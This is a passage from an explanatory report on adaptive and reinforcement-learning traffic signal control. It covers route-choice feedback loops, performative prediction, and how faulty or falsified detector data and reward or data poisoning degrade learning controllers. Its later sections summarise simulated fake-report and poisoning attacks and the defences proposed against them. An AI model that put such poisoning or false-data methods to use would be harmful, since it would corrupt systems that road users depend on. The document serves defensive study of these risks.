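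A policy that is updated only periodically cannot adapt to changes between updates. Online learning may not help with a sudden closure either, because the controller gathers experience only as fast as traffic arrives, and the road may reopen before it has learned much. Variable traffic slows learning further. In *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition*, training converged well with a constant 1,600 vehicles an hour. When the flow varied, eventually between 800 and 2,800, the reward swung widely and improved much more slowly. Gradual changes leave enough time to learn, but monthly retraining can follow those as well. The case for online learning is therefore strongest when a change lasts for weeks and nobody can simulate it well. Even then, the controller must learn quickly enough for the benefits to outweigh the harm done by its trials.

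One compromise is to let the controller learn only a small part of its rule. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) keeps a hand-written rule that chooses phases by comparing traffic before and after the junction. Learning adjusts only how much weight each version of that comparison gets. Under the paper's assumptions, queues provably remain stable whatever weights the program learns, as long as some controller could keep them stable with capacity to spare. Forgetting or a bad trial could still lengthen delays, but could not by itself make queues grow without limit. The proof does not cover the overloaded junction in the example above, where no division of green time can serve everyone.

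## How do drivers' reactions turn a sensible controller against its purpose?

The overloaded junction in the last example received the same 34 vehicles a minute whatever its signals did. Real drivers may take another route when a light keeps them waiting, which creates a feedback loop between green splits and route choice. This loop can form around any adaptive controller, whether or not it learns.

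Smith (2009) writes in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* that Allsop was the first to state, in the 1970s, that engineers have to consider route choice when they optimise signals. The best-understood examples are mathematical and have only a few routes, so readers can follow the loop between signal settings and route choice step by step.

### A quicker link that slows everyone down

Smith starts from a network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Six units of traffic travel from an origin to a destination by two routes. Each route has one link where the travel time is ten times the flow, and another where it is 50 plus the flow. With three units on each route, every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83.

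Now someone builds a connecting link, so that drivers can use both of the links without the fixed 50. Crossing it takes 10 plus the flow on it. Drivers switch until two units use each of the three routes, and every journey then takes 92. No driver can save time by switching alone, so the traffic stays in this state, which traffic engineers call an equilibrium.

Smith treats the fixed time on the connecting link as something a controller could set. If it is 23 instead of 10, nobody gains from using the link, and journeys take 83 again. At values in between, some drivers use the link. If the controller then cuts the fixed time by one unit, those drivers save time at first, but once others have joined them, every journey takes about 0.7 units longer than before the cut.

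### How a signal can halve a network's capacity

In Smith's next network, two routes to the same destination meet at a signal. Route 1 is shorter, but route 2 is twice as wide and has twice the saturation flow. With continuous green, route 1 could pass, say, 30 vehicles a minute and route 2 could pass 60.

At the start, drivers have settled so that both routes take equally long. Since route 1 is shorter, its drivers must be waiting longer at the signal. Suppose also that route 1 carries more of the traffic. A controller that tries to reduce delay then sets off the following sequence:

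1. Route 1 has more vehicles and each waits longer, so the controller moves a little green time from route 2 to route 1. For the current flows, total delay falls.
2. Route 1 is now quicker than route 2, and a few drivers switch to it.
3. The switching makes the two routes equally slow again. Route 1 still has the longer wait at the signal and now carries even more traffic, so the controller has the same reason as before to move green time.

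The sequence ends with all the traffic and all the green time on route 1. Each ten percentage points of green time moved to route 1 reduces the network's capacity by three vehicles a minute. The network can pass 45 vehicles a minute with an even split but only 30 with the final one, half of what it could pass with all the green on route 2. If 40 vehicles arrive each minute, queues grow without limit once route 1 has more than two thirds of the green.

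Each decision was right for the traffic the controller measured. Their combined harm depends on demand. If only 20 vehicles a minute arrive, the same sequence puts everyone on the shorter route, which has enough capacity for them. The outcome also depends on route 1 carrying more traffic at the start. If most drivers began on route 2, a controller that minimises delay might favour that route instead.

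A learning controller could in principle detect that moving green to route 1 is a mistake, since its reward covers the future as well as the present. But if drivers change route from one day to the next, the penalty comes a day or more after the decision. With a decision every ten seconds and a discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier examples, a reward ten minutes away counts for 0.2 per cent of its value. Even with a factor of 0.999, a reward a day away counts for less than 0.02 per cent. In a simulator where every vehicle keeps its route, the penalty never occurs.

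### Two identical routes and a tipping point

In the first network, the routes differ and the controller ends up favouring the wrong one. *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control* (Smith and Mounce, 2011) shows that the loop can also disrupt a network with two identical routes. The signal in the paper's model quickly adjusts its green split to equalise the degree of saturation on both approaches, a policy known as equisaturation. SCATS is also designed to equalise the degree of saturation on conflicting approaches.

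The travel time on route 1, in minutes, is

C1 = K + A T H1 + B T H1 / [ s G1 ( s G1 − T H1 ) ]

T is the total flow in vehicles a minute, H1 is the share of it on route 1, G1 is the share of green time that route 1 gets, and s is the saturation flow. K is the fixed part of the travel time, and A is how much the running time grows with each extra vehicle a minute. The last term is the signal delay, from a standard formula in which B is 0.45. The formula for route 2 is the same, with H2 and G2 in place of H1 and G1.

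Equal degrees of saturation require H1/G1 = H2/G2, so each route's share of green must equal its share of traffic. With G1 = H1, the delay at the signal becomes

B T / [ s H1 ( s − T ) ]

The delay is therefore shorter on the busier route. With s = 30 and T = 20, drivers wait 3.6 seconds on each route if traffic splits evenly. If it splits 80:20, they wait about 2 seconds on the busy route and 9 on the quiet one. This draws drivers to the busy route, while its longer running time deters them. Subtracting the two travel times shows which effect is stronger:

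C1 − C2 = T ( H1 − H2 ) [ A − B / ( s ( s − T ) H1 H2 ) ]

Suppose route 1 is the busier one. If the square bracket is positive, route 1 is also the slower one, so drivers leave it and the traffic evens out. If the bracket is negative, the busier route is quicker and attracts still more drivers. The product H1 H2 is largest at an even split, where it equals ¼. If the bracket is negative even there, it is negative for every split. This happens when T exceeds

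s − 4B / (A s)

With A = 0.01, the threshold is 30 − 1.8/0.3, or 24 vehicles a minute. Below it, traffic returns to an even split after a small disturbance, but there are also two tipping points, where the bracket is exactly zero:

H1 = ½ ± √( ¼ − B / [ A s ( s − T ) ] )

At 20 vehicles a minute, the tipping points are about 82 and 18 per cent. If more than 82 per cent of drivers use one route, the rest follow. The two tipping points and the even split meet at 24 vehicles a minute. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation because a graph of the possible equilibria against total flow is shaped like a pitchfork. The table gives the travel time beyond the fixed part K, calculated from the same formulas.

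| Vehicles a minute | Share on one route that tips the balance | Even split, seconds | All on one route, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| 23 | 69% | 12.8 | 16.8 |
| 26 | anything above 50% | 19.5 | 21.5 |
| 28 | anything above 50% | 33.6 | 29.4 |

At 26 vehicles a minute, the even split is unstable. When all the traffic moves to one route, the travel time beyond K rises from 0.325 to 0.358 minutes. Delay at the signal halves, from 11.7 to 5.9 seconds, but the extra running time on the crowded route doubles, from 7.8 to 15.6 seconds. An operator who measured only delay at the junction would see a large improvement even though journeys had become longer.

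The loss is small, at two seconds per journey, and above 27 vehicles a minute the one-sided state is quicker than the even split under the formulas. The example is therefore better evidence that the loop is hard to predict than that it causes severe delay. Above the threshold, chance determines which route drivers abandon. Temporary events can have lasting effects below the threshold. At 23 vehicles a minute, roadworks that push 70 per cent of drivers onto one route are enough to cause the one-sided state, and the drivers will not return when the works end.

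The example leaves out the minimum green times that real signals have. If each route always got at least 10 per cent of the green, the same formulas at 26 vehicles a minute would settle with about 8 per cent of drivers on the neglected route, so the route would stay open but the collapse would still happen.

### P0, a policy designed for drivers who react

Smith proposed a different rule in 1979, called P0. For a junction with two approaches, the controller adjusts the green split until

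s1 d1 = s2 d2

where s is the saturation flow of each approach and d the delay per vehicle there. In the first network s2 is twice s1, so P0 makes drivers on the narrow route wait twice as long as those on the wide one.

That longer wait sends drivers to the wide route, route 2. Suppose route 2 takes two minutes longer than route 1 when the roads are empty. In light traffic, everyone uses route 1. As demand grows, so do the delays, until drivers wait four minutes on route 1 and two on route 2, and the two journeys take equally long. If demand grows further, drivers move to route 2 and the controller shifts green time to it. Near full capacity, everyone is on route 2, which can pass 60 vehicles a minute instead of 30. But while both routes are in use, every driver's journey takes four minutes longer than it would on an empty route 1.

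Smith, Liu and Mounce (2015), in *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability*, prove more generally that travel times stay bounded if the network can serve the demand and neither the controller nor the drivers change too much in one day. In their model, some drivers may switch each day to a route that was quicker the day before, and the controller may move some green time to a phase with higher pressure. A phase's pressure is the sum, over its approaches, of saturation flow multiplied by delay. The proof covers networks of any layout, but it requires steady demand and a model without explicit queues.

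The same paper shows that max-pressure control can fail where P0 succeeds. Its example has one junction and four routes. The shortest route can carry two vehicles a second and has a phase to itself. Three longer routes share the other phase and can each carry one vehicle a second. Since the shortest route must have at least three sevenths of the green, the junction can serve at most 18/7, or about 2.57, vehicles a second.

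Suppose green time is split evenly and drivers wait 60 seconds on the short route and 50, 49 and 48 seconds on the other three, so all four journeys take the same time. The queue on each route equals the delay times the rate at which vehicles leave, so 60 vehicles queue on the short route and about 74 on the other three combined. Max-pressure control multiplies each queue by its route's saturation flow and compares 120 with 74, so it moves green time to the short route. P0 multiplies each delay by the saturation flow instead and compares 120 with 147, so it moves green time to the longer routes.

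Smith, Liu and Mounce use a version of max-pressure that can shift green time gradually, and show that it keeps favouring the short route as long as drivers keep the journey times equal. If demand is between 2 and 2.57 vehicles a second, the short route cannot carry all the traffic, so queues grow even though the junction has enough capacity. A related policy from 2013, which makes green shares proportional to an exponential function of the pressures, fails only between 2.5 and 2.57. Any guarantee for max-pressure that depends on fixed routes therefore does not apply to a network where drivers choose their routes.

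P0 also has limits. In the four-route example, queues stack at the stop line and take up no road. Smith, Viti and colleagues (2023), in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail*, give an example in which queues occupy space and P0 fails to maximise capacity, even when each road has room for a very long queue. *Traffic control which maximises network throughput* gives two networks where smooth versions of both P0 and max-pressure serve fewer vehicles the further demand rises above capacity. In the remedy given there, the controller stops adapting once demand passes a set level and keeps the green times it had at that level, so throughput stays at its maximum.

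### When the same traffic has two outcomes

Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, tested P0 at levels of demand below capacity. Their two-route network resembles Smith's, with free travel times of 30 and 60 and a second route twice as wide as the first. They calculated every equilibrium at each level of demand and checked whether traffic would return to each one after a small disturbance.

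With the usual formulas for delay at signals, they found two stable equilibria at moderate demand. In one, everyone uses the short route. In the other, drivers use both routes, and each journey takes 90 (the short route's 30 plus a wait of 60, or the long route's 60 plus a wait of 30). The first is quicker, but which one occurs depends on earlier traffic conditions, an effect engineers call hysteresis. As demand rises, drivers stay on the short route until that equilibrium disappears, and then many switch to the long route. When demand falls again, drivers on the long route keep the pressure there high, so the signal keeps giving it green and the slower state persists.

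The result depends on the delay formula. Satsukawa and colleagues also tried a general road-delay function with two common settings. The setting commonly used in the United States produced only one equilibrium at each level of demand. The setting often used in Japan again produced two stable equilibria, but the slower one was now the state with everyone on the short route. Advice such as "send drivers back to the short route after the peak" could therefore be right for one city and wrong for another. The analysis also assumes that drivers settle into a new equilibrium at each level of demand. This is plausible over seasons, but over a single evening it would require many drivers to follow live traffic information.

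### Retraining on traffic that reacts

Machine-learning researchers study the same loop as performative prediction, a framework Perdomo and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model's predictions change the behaviour they are meant to predict, so each version of the model helps to produce the data for the next. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) applies this framework to traffic signals.

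A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data collected while it runs gives the same model back. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the training error rises away from the best settings, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of that error. Retraining can be thought of as a correction that the shift in the data partly undoes, and the condition requires the undone part to be smaller than the correction.

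In the pitchfork example, suppose the operator resets the green split once a month to match each route's share of last month's traffic, and drivers settle into a new equilibrium between resets. If the training error is half the squared difference between the share of green and the share of traffic, then γ and β are both 1. Retraining therefore converges if shifting one percentage point of green shifts less than one percentage point of traffic. Near the even split, the formulas of Smith and Mounce give a shift of 0.86 points at 20 vehicles a minute, exactly 1 at 24, and 1.04 at 26. The limit for retraining in this case is therefore the same as the traffic threshold, 24 vehicles a minute.

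The theorem requires the condition to hold for all settings, but at 20 vehicles a minute it fails far from the even split, so more than one stable outcome is possible. If all the traffic is on one route, next month's data will again favour giving that route all the green, although journeys would be four seconds shorter with an even split. The operator's own data would not show that the even split is better. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the general result that a model can be stable without being the best, or the best without being stable.

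Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. A traffic version would be a program that forecasts which of two roads will be busy and shows the forecast to drivers. If everyone avoids that road, the other one becomes busy, so the retrained program forecasts traffic there and everyone switches back.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is strong convexity, which roughly means that the training error forms a single bowl. Neural networks generally violate it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without assuming strong convexity in the network's weights, but it makes a slightly different assumption about how the data change in response to the model. These results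 concern predictions, whereas a signal controller also makes decisions whose effects build up in queues. The results are therefore a more reliable guide to what can go wrong than to whether a particular controller is safe.

### Anticipating drivers instead of following them

Instead of adjusting signals to follow drivers, an authority can predict how drivers will respond and set the timings accordingly. *The myth of traffic-responsive signal control* (Evers and Proost, 2015) compares the two approaches as a game in which one side moves first. Under responsive control, drivers choose their routes and the signal then gives green time in proportion to flow. Under anticipatory control, the authority sets the signal first, knowing how drivers will react.

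In one model, two routes meet at a signal and only route 1 can become congested. Suppose that, excluding waits at the signal, route 1 takes 300 seconds when empty and 310 when it carries all the traffic, while route 2 always takes 320. The signal cycle is 60 seconds. If everyone uses route 2, responsive control gives it nearly all the green time. A driver who tried route 1 would then wait an average of 30 seconds at the signal, for a total of 330. So everyone stays on route 2, although each driver would save ten seconds if they all switched together. An authority that anticipates how drivers will react gives route 1 permanent green, which leads them to switch.

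Evers and Proost prove that responsive control never does better than anticipatory control in this model and sometimes does worse. But the model assumes constant, known demand, which removes the main reason for adaptive signals. Evers and Proost acknowledge that random demand could reduce the advantage of anticipation. The best anticipatory setting also gives one route a permanent red, which is possible only because nobody in the model lives along it.

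Smith wrote in 2009 that there was still no reliable automatic way to find signal changes certain to help a whole network once drivers had responded. Predictions of drivers' responses can also be wrong, and an authority that commits to a prediction may do worse than one that follows the measured flows.

### Navigation apps

Drivers who choose a route by habit may take weeks to respond to a change in signals, while a navigation app can respond within minutes. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who use live information to reconsider their route at every junction. The model has no traffic signals, so it isolates the drivers' side of the feedback loop between drivers and signals.

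In the model, traffic swings back and forth between two identical congested roads without settling. While the first road is denser, the app keeps reducing the number of drivers it sends there. By the time the densities are equal, most new arrivals are heading for the second road, which then becomes the denser one. In free-flowing traffic the swings die out, because vehicles leave a fuller road at a higher rate.

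To stop the swings, Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose making drivers' reaction rate depend on how far travel times exceed their equilibrium values. In the congested two-road model, uniformly slower reactions would make the swings take longer but would not stop them.

Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, look at the displayed information instead. They study parallel roads and prove that traffic near its equilibrium settles there if

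ℓ < 2μ / (λ η)

Here ℓ is the steepest rate at which the displayed information changes with traffic density, μ is the slowest rate at which a road's outflow rises with density, λ is the incoming flow, and η is how strongly drivers respond to the information. If drivers become twice as responsive, the display can be at most half as sensitive to density. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a display that violates it might still work. It applies only below the density at which roads become congested.

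Neither study shows what happens when an app and an adaptive signal react to each other. Both suggest that the risk increases as more drivers follow live information, because drivers' response to a change in green time becomes larger and faster.

### Vehicles that switch together

The drivers discussed so far each acted alone. A company that runs many self-driving cars could move several at once, which would give it a new way to influence an adaptive signal. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025) demonstrate this in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, using a traffic simulator with 15 vehicles, ten of them autonomous.

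All 15 drivers start on the shorter of two routes, and none would gain by switching alone. The signal has a 50-second cycle and normally gives the longer route 19 seconds of green and the shorter route 21. It changes this split only after a day when at least two vehicles use the longer route. From the next day, the longer route gets 31 seconds and the shorter route gets 9.

Psarou and colleagues follow a group of three autonomous vehicles. After the switch and the change of signal timing, their journeys take 52, 52 and 57 seconds instead of 58, 59 and 59, but an autonomous vehicle outside the group takes 77 seconds instead of 27. The average for all ten autonomous vehicles rises from 48 to 57 seconds, and the paper reports an increase of about 30 per cent for all traffic. The vehicle that lost the most time can then save time by joining the group, and the traffic settles into a new stable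 state that is still slower on average than the original.

This cannot happen with fixed signals in the same model. The last vehicle in the group to pass through would be at least as quick if it took the longer route alone, because no group members would be ahead of it. If it gained from switching with the group, it would also have gained from switching alone, so it would already have left the short route. This reasoning fails with an adaptive signal because extra vehicles can make a route faster.

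Groups of this kind could form under 244 of the tested combinations of green times, thresholds and numbers of human drivers, so the effect does not depend on one choice of settings. But all the combinations share the same small network and a signal that jumps between two plans. SCOOT adjusts its signals in small steps, which would probably give a group less to gain. The organiser also has to know everyone's departure times and the signal's rules. Psarou and colleagues think that a large fleet operator could obtain these from past data and simulate the next day's traffic overnight. The detectors would be correctly reporting real vehicles, unlike in an attack with false data.

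### Do real drivers reroute enough to matter?

Smith's argument about the narrow and the wide route holds even if most people drive the same way every day. It requires only that some drivers and some green time move whenever there is a reason to. How fast they move determines how long the collapse takes, but not where it ends. A traffic engineer might still object that most people barely notice a few seconds' delay.

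That answer is complete only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If the collapse takes two years, demand will change and engineers may reset the timings long before it finishes. Drivers who adapt slowly therefore give a city some protection, but they also make the problem harder to trace to the signals that cause it.

The share of drivers willing to change routes at all matters more. Suppose that in the pitchfork example, 40 per cent of drivers always use route 1, another 40 per cent always use route 2, and the remaining 20 per cent take whichever is quicker. At 26 vehicles a minute the even split is still unstable, but it cannot shift beyond 60:40. The average travel time, excluding the fixed part, then rises from 19.5 to about 19.8 seconds, a difference drivers would not notice.

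The incentive to switch is also tiny at first. At 26 vehicles a minute, the busier route is less than one second quicker when the split reaches 55:45, and about 13 seconds quicker at 80:20. Drivers who rely on their own experience might never start switching, whereas an app that ranks routes by predicted travel time could redirect drivers over a difference of a second. So the objection is persuasive for a town where few people use live navigation, but less so where most do.

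The evidence from real roads is indirect. Bianchin and Pasqualetti found their model consistent with traffic densities recorded on two parallel motorways in Southern California on Friday 6 March 2020. But one day of data cannot establish that route switching caused the changes in density, and the comparison did not involve adaptive signals. Smith and Mounce wrote that the rate at which drivers switch routes is uncertain even in a two-route network, and they called for empirical studies.

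A city could measure drivers' response directly by shifting a few percentage points of green time from one route to another, holding the new split for several months, and counting how much traffic follows. In the pitchfork example, a five-point shift in green time moves 4.3 points of traffic at 20 vehicles a minute, where the even split is stable, and 5.2 points at 26, where it is unstable. The city would need to count for a long time to tell these cases apart, because they differ by less than one vehicle in a hundred and traffic can easily vary by more than that from week to week.

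## What do faulty or falsified data do to a learning controller?

Failed detectors and falsified data can make a controller respond to vehicles that do not exist or ignore ones that do. If the controller's policy is frozen, the bad decisions last only as long as the bad data, but a controller that learns online can also build the errors into its policy and may keep making bad decisions after the data are corrected.

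### From the detector to the decision

Loops in the road should register vehicles waiting at a red light. Chen and colleagues describe them as accurate in any weather but vulnerable to wear. A dead loop registers no vehicles, however many are waiting, while a stuck one keeps registering a vehicle after it has left. Video and radar detectors are less accurate in bad weather, and video is also less accurate at night. An official in Gurugram acknowledged that dust can blur cameras too.

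Software then turns the signal into a count. It may miss a motorcycle behind a van, or count two motorcycles side by side as one vehicle. Trucks can inflate the count.

Road agencies report that weak wireless signals often delay data or keep it from reaching the controller. If a lane discharges one vehicle every two seconds, a count that is 20 seconds old includes ten vehicles that have already left.

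Finally, a program converts the feed into the inputs that the policy was trained on. Chen and colleagues note that agencies use detection zones of different sizes and that detectors report at different intervals. If a supplier switches from 10-second to 30-second counts and nobody adjusts the program, the controller receives counts about three times as large. A check for broken detectors would find nothing, because the detectors work and their counts are correct.

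Researchers have paid little attention to these steps. In a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of papers on learning controllers named no specific source of data. Kwesiga and colleagues say that sensor failures are common in real deployments but leave testing them to future work.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. The designers of SURTRAC, an adaptive controller in use on real streets, tolerated overestimates of a queue because the extra green time provides some slack. To reduce underestimates, they compared counts at the stop line with counts further upstream. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, moderate overestimates significantly improved adaptive control. Overestimating probably works only if the error is similar on every approach. If detectors overcount vehicles on only one approach, it gets extra green time and the others get less.

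### Missing readings in simulation

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019) ran an early test in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They simulated one junction with traffic volumes from real loop-detector data and made failed sensors report a queue of zero. The controller's input for each phase was the longest queue on any of its lanes, so one failed sensor affected this input only if it hid the longest queue. The controller also received the time since each phase last had a green light, which detector faults cannot affect.

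The researchers trained controllers with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any single input. When no sensors failed, journeys averaged 202 seconds under the learning controller, 300 under actuated control and 341 under fixed timings. The table gives average journey times, in seconds, when sensors failed.

| Failure | Single lanes, no dropout | Single lanes, dropout | Whole phases, no dropout | Whole phases, dropout |
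|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short bursts, about 16% of the time | 315 | 222 | 355 | 286 |
| Bursts ten times longer, same total | 259 | 233 | 437 | 281 |
| One input dead for two hours | 223 | 215 | 241 | 234 |

Rodrigues and Azevedo conclude that the learning controller still outperformed fixed and actuated control in every scenario, but it did so only with dropout. Without dropout, it did worse than actuated control in three of the six cases, and worse than fixed timings in two of those three. The actuated controller had the advantage of perfect data. But the learning controller had trained on the same kinds of failure it faced in the test, which a city cannot count on.

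More recently, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HALight*, hid a random share of lanes for an hour at a time in simulations of two road networks in Hangzhou. In heavy traffic on one network, vehicles waited an average of 56 seconds under fixed-time control and 27 seconds under a Q-learning controller that was shared by all the junctions and could observe every lane. The Q-learning controller's average wait rose to 64 seconds with 20 per cent of lanes hidden and 86 seconds with 30 per cent hidden. At 40 per cent, its training failed to settle. In moderate traffic, the Q-learning controller remained slightly better than fixed-time control with 30 per cent of lanes hidden.

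HALight, the team's own controller, gives each junction its own policy and lets neighbouring junctions exchange short messages about their traffic. In heavy traffic with 40 per cent of lanes hidden, vehicles waited 37 seconds. They waited 95 seconds when the same training method was used without messages, but only 40 seconds with a different method, also without messages. Messages can therefore compensate for missing detectors, but the choice of training method can matter as much.

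In further tests, losing up to half of the messages or delaying them by up to 50 seconds changed average travel time by less than about 0.6 seconds. HALight had trained with perfect communication, so the messages may have helped mainly during training.

### False reports

Some controllers rely on radio reports from connected vehicles instead of roadside detectors, so outsiders could also disrupt them by sending false reports. Roadside equipment can also be vulnerable. According to Roads & Bridges' *Vulnerability analysis and defense framework*, a security researcher found flaws in New York City's wireless vehicle detectors that would let an outsider send false data to the traffic control system. The measurements of the delay such data cause come from simulators.

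*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) tested a frozen policy at a simulated junction in Cologne. With honest reports, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average. False reports of extra vehicles on one approach raised this to 15.4 seconds, and doubling the limit on false vehicles raised it to 27.2. With the lower limit, the targeted approach's share of green time rose from 46 to 66 per cent, and the average wait on the other three approaches rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds.

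Even in the worse case, the learning controller outperformed the fixed-time plan, under which vehicles waited 38.9 seconds. The fixed-time plan performed so badly that it may have been unsuited to the junction, so this is weak evidence that a controller given false data is better than a good fixed plan.

*Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs* (Stern and Kiani, University of Minnesota, 2026) reports simulations of four junctions in Hennepin County with real traffic volumes. Stern and Kiani added false vehicles to the counts at all four junctions, at five levels of severity, and ran each level ten times. Without false data, the learning controllers left fewer vehicles standing than fixed-time control in both peak and off-peak traffic. Their performance worsened as the false counts grew, while the fixed-time signals performed as before. The report gives these results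 as graphs, without percentages.

Some of the fragility in the Minnesota simulation may come from short training. Its controllers trained for only ten runs of 200 steps, or about 100 minutes of traffic if the simulator's time units are seconds. Those of Kwesiga and colleagues needed hundreds of simulated hours.

Other simulations also found substantial effects. A poster abstract from CERIAS (2026), Purdue University's security research centre, reports that falsified detections increased average delay by 62.5 per cent under a learning controller. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (2021) found that vehicles could shorten their own journeys by coordinating false reports, but the effect weakened as more vehicles took part.

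There is less evidence on defences. Stern and Kiani write in their abstract that "federation", or sharing data between junctions, can overcome the vulnerability. But in the experiment they describe, they changed the reward so that each controller considered only its own junction and its immediate neighbours instead of the whole network. This reduced the number of stopped vehicles in a test with milder falsification than the main experiment. In CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, Stern calls comparing vehicle counts between junctions promising, but the simulation did not include this.

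Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether reports from different approaches are consistent and whether a queue has grown faster than is physically possible, but they have not tested these checks either. Cryptographic signatures do not solve the problem, because a valid signature identifies the sender's credentials but does not show that the report is true.

One tested defence is to correct the readings before they reach the controller. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained on traffic from several cities to estimate the true traffic from corrupted readings. In simulation, it reduced average travel time by about 7 per cent when readings were noisy or falsified and by about 13 per cent when sensors dropped out, though the abstract does not name the baseline. The researchers also tested it on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels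 disabled. In a separate nine-hour test with physical sensors and a commercial signal controller, it ran fast enough to support a decision every second.

MDRC starts only after another program has flagged the data as suspect. In the 30-second counts example, the data would not be flagged unless somebody had written a check for changes in the feed.

### Errors that outlast the repair

Suppose an online learner observes queues through loop detectors but calculates its reward, which is the negative of the total queue, from a camera. In one traffic situation, keeping the north–south green is worth −60 and switching is worth −57, so the controller should switch. At the next step, eight vehicles will be waiting on the east–west road if it keeps the green, and three if it switches.

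Now dirt blocks the camera's view of the east–west road. The reward no longer includes the vehicles there, so keeping the green appears to be worth −52 and switching −54, if the values of later states are held fixed for simplicity. A frozen policy would behave as before, because it does not use the reward after deployment. The online learner's estimates gradually move to the new values, and it starts to keep the green.

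The policy still stores −52 and −54 after someone cleans the camera. With a learning rate of 0.1, the controller makes the wrong choice the next three times it meets this situation, and ten times in total before it reliably switches. The error soon disappears if the situation occurs every few minutes, but it could last a whole season if the situation occurs only after big football matches.

A dead loop detector that supplies both the state and the reward causes a different error. The controller records what happens on a crowded road as if the road were empty. If the controller uses a neural network, the shared weights can spread that error to situations that did not involve the detector.

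Stored experience can prolong the harm after a fault is repaired. The simulated controller mentioned earlier stores less than five days of traffic, so a two-day fault would fill 43 per cent of its store with bad data. If it discards the oldest experiences first, it would keep training on some of that data for more than four days after the repair.

Bad data can last even longer when a program is retrained periodically, because the archive may keep them for years. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) shows that an attacker can make a program learn a policy of the attacker's choice by altering only the rewards in a stored dataset. Corrupting the data a program learns from is called data poisoning. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers programs that learn continuously, where falsified rewards can change the policy while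 it is in use. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) explains how falsified rewards could teach a radio network's control program that good actions are harmful.

Ordinary faults, not only attacks, can corrupt training. *DiffLight* (2024) treats missing traffic data as a problem for learning as well as for decisions, because missing readings also leave gaps in the rewards. Its method is designed to keep those gaps from interfering with training.

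Some harm can also outlast a fault when the policy is frozen, because queues take time to clear and drivers who changed route during the fault may not change back. But the controller's rule has not changed, so repairing the detector is enough to restore its decisions. With online learning, someone also has to remove the data recorded during the fault and then retrain the policy or restore an earlier copy. Nobody seems to have measured, even in simulation, how long a signal controller's performance suffers after such a repair.

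### What a data supplier can promise

A supplier of traffic counts can know which of its devices are working, what they cover and when their software changes. It usually cannot know how close to capacity a junction runs, what other data the controller uses, or whether the controller learns from the counts.

These factors determine how much harm an error does. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, with 30 per cent of lanes hidden, the shared network performed slightly better than fixed-time control in moderate traffic but much worse in heavy traffic. A supplier therefore cannot honestly promise that its data are good enough for signal control in general, but it can promise properties that the operator can check. The figures in this table are illustrations, not an existing standard.

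| Property | A possible promise | How the operator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every lane delivers at least 95% of its readings each day | Count the readings received from each lane |
| Delay | 99% of readings arrive within two seconds | Compare the time of measurement with the time of arrival |
| Error by vehicle type | The feed misses at most 3% of cars and 10% of motorcycles, day or night | Count vehicles by hand on sample video |
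| Missing data | The feed marks a failed reading as missing, never as zero | Disconnect a detector during a test |
| Changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of new zones, intervals, units or software | Compare each notice with the feed's settings and recent counts |

The coverage promise applies to each lane because an average can hide a dead detector. In a city with 100 lanes, 98 per cent coverage overall could mean that two lanes send no data. Individual lanes also matter because, in the simulations in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, the share of vehicles missed on an affected lane mattered much more than the number of lanes affected. Combining detector counts with connected-vehicle data made the controller less sensitive to missed vehicles.

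Total counts can hide errors too. A feed that misses ten motorcycles and counts ten trucks twice reports the right total, but it may give the wrong queue on every lane. Checking each vehicle type separately takes a reasonable amount of work, because a sample of 200 motorcycles will usually measure a true miss rate of 10 per cent to within about four percentage points.

Marking missing readings helps any program that fills the gaps. *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes between cases where the missing values are marked and cases where the program has to infer which values are missing. Inferring this can add much more noise, because the program has to account for every place where a value might be missing. It has to do this when a zero could mean either an empty lane or a dead detector.

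Notice of changes is useful only if the designer has recorded what data the policy requires. A supplier might see a move to 30-second counts as a routine way to save bandwidth, and an operator might accept it without knowing that the policy was trained on 10-second counts. A dated notice would also help investigators trace a later failure to the feed, although the supplier's liability is a separate question.

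## How can operators tell that a controller has gone wrong?

Unlike the jams in Sibiu, a slow failure may never produce an obviously bad day. Average delay at a junction varies by several seconds from day to day, which can hide a slight increase each week.

To detect a failure, operators can check the controller's inputs, its decisions, the outcomes for travellers, and the policy itself after each update. Each check misses failures that another would catch.

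### Inputs, decisions, outcomes and updates

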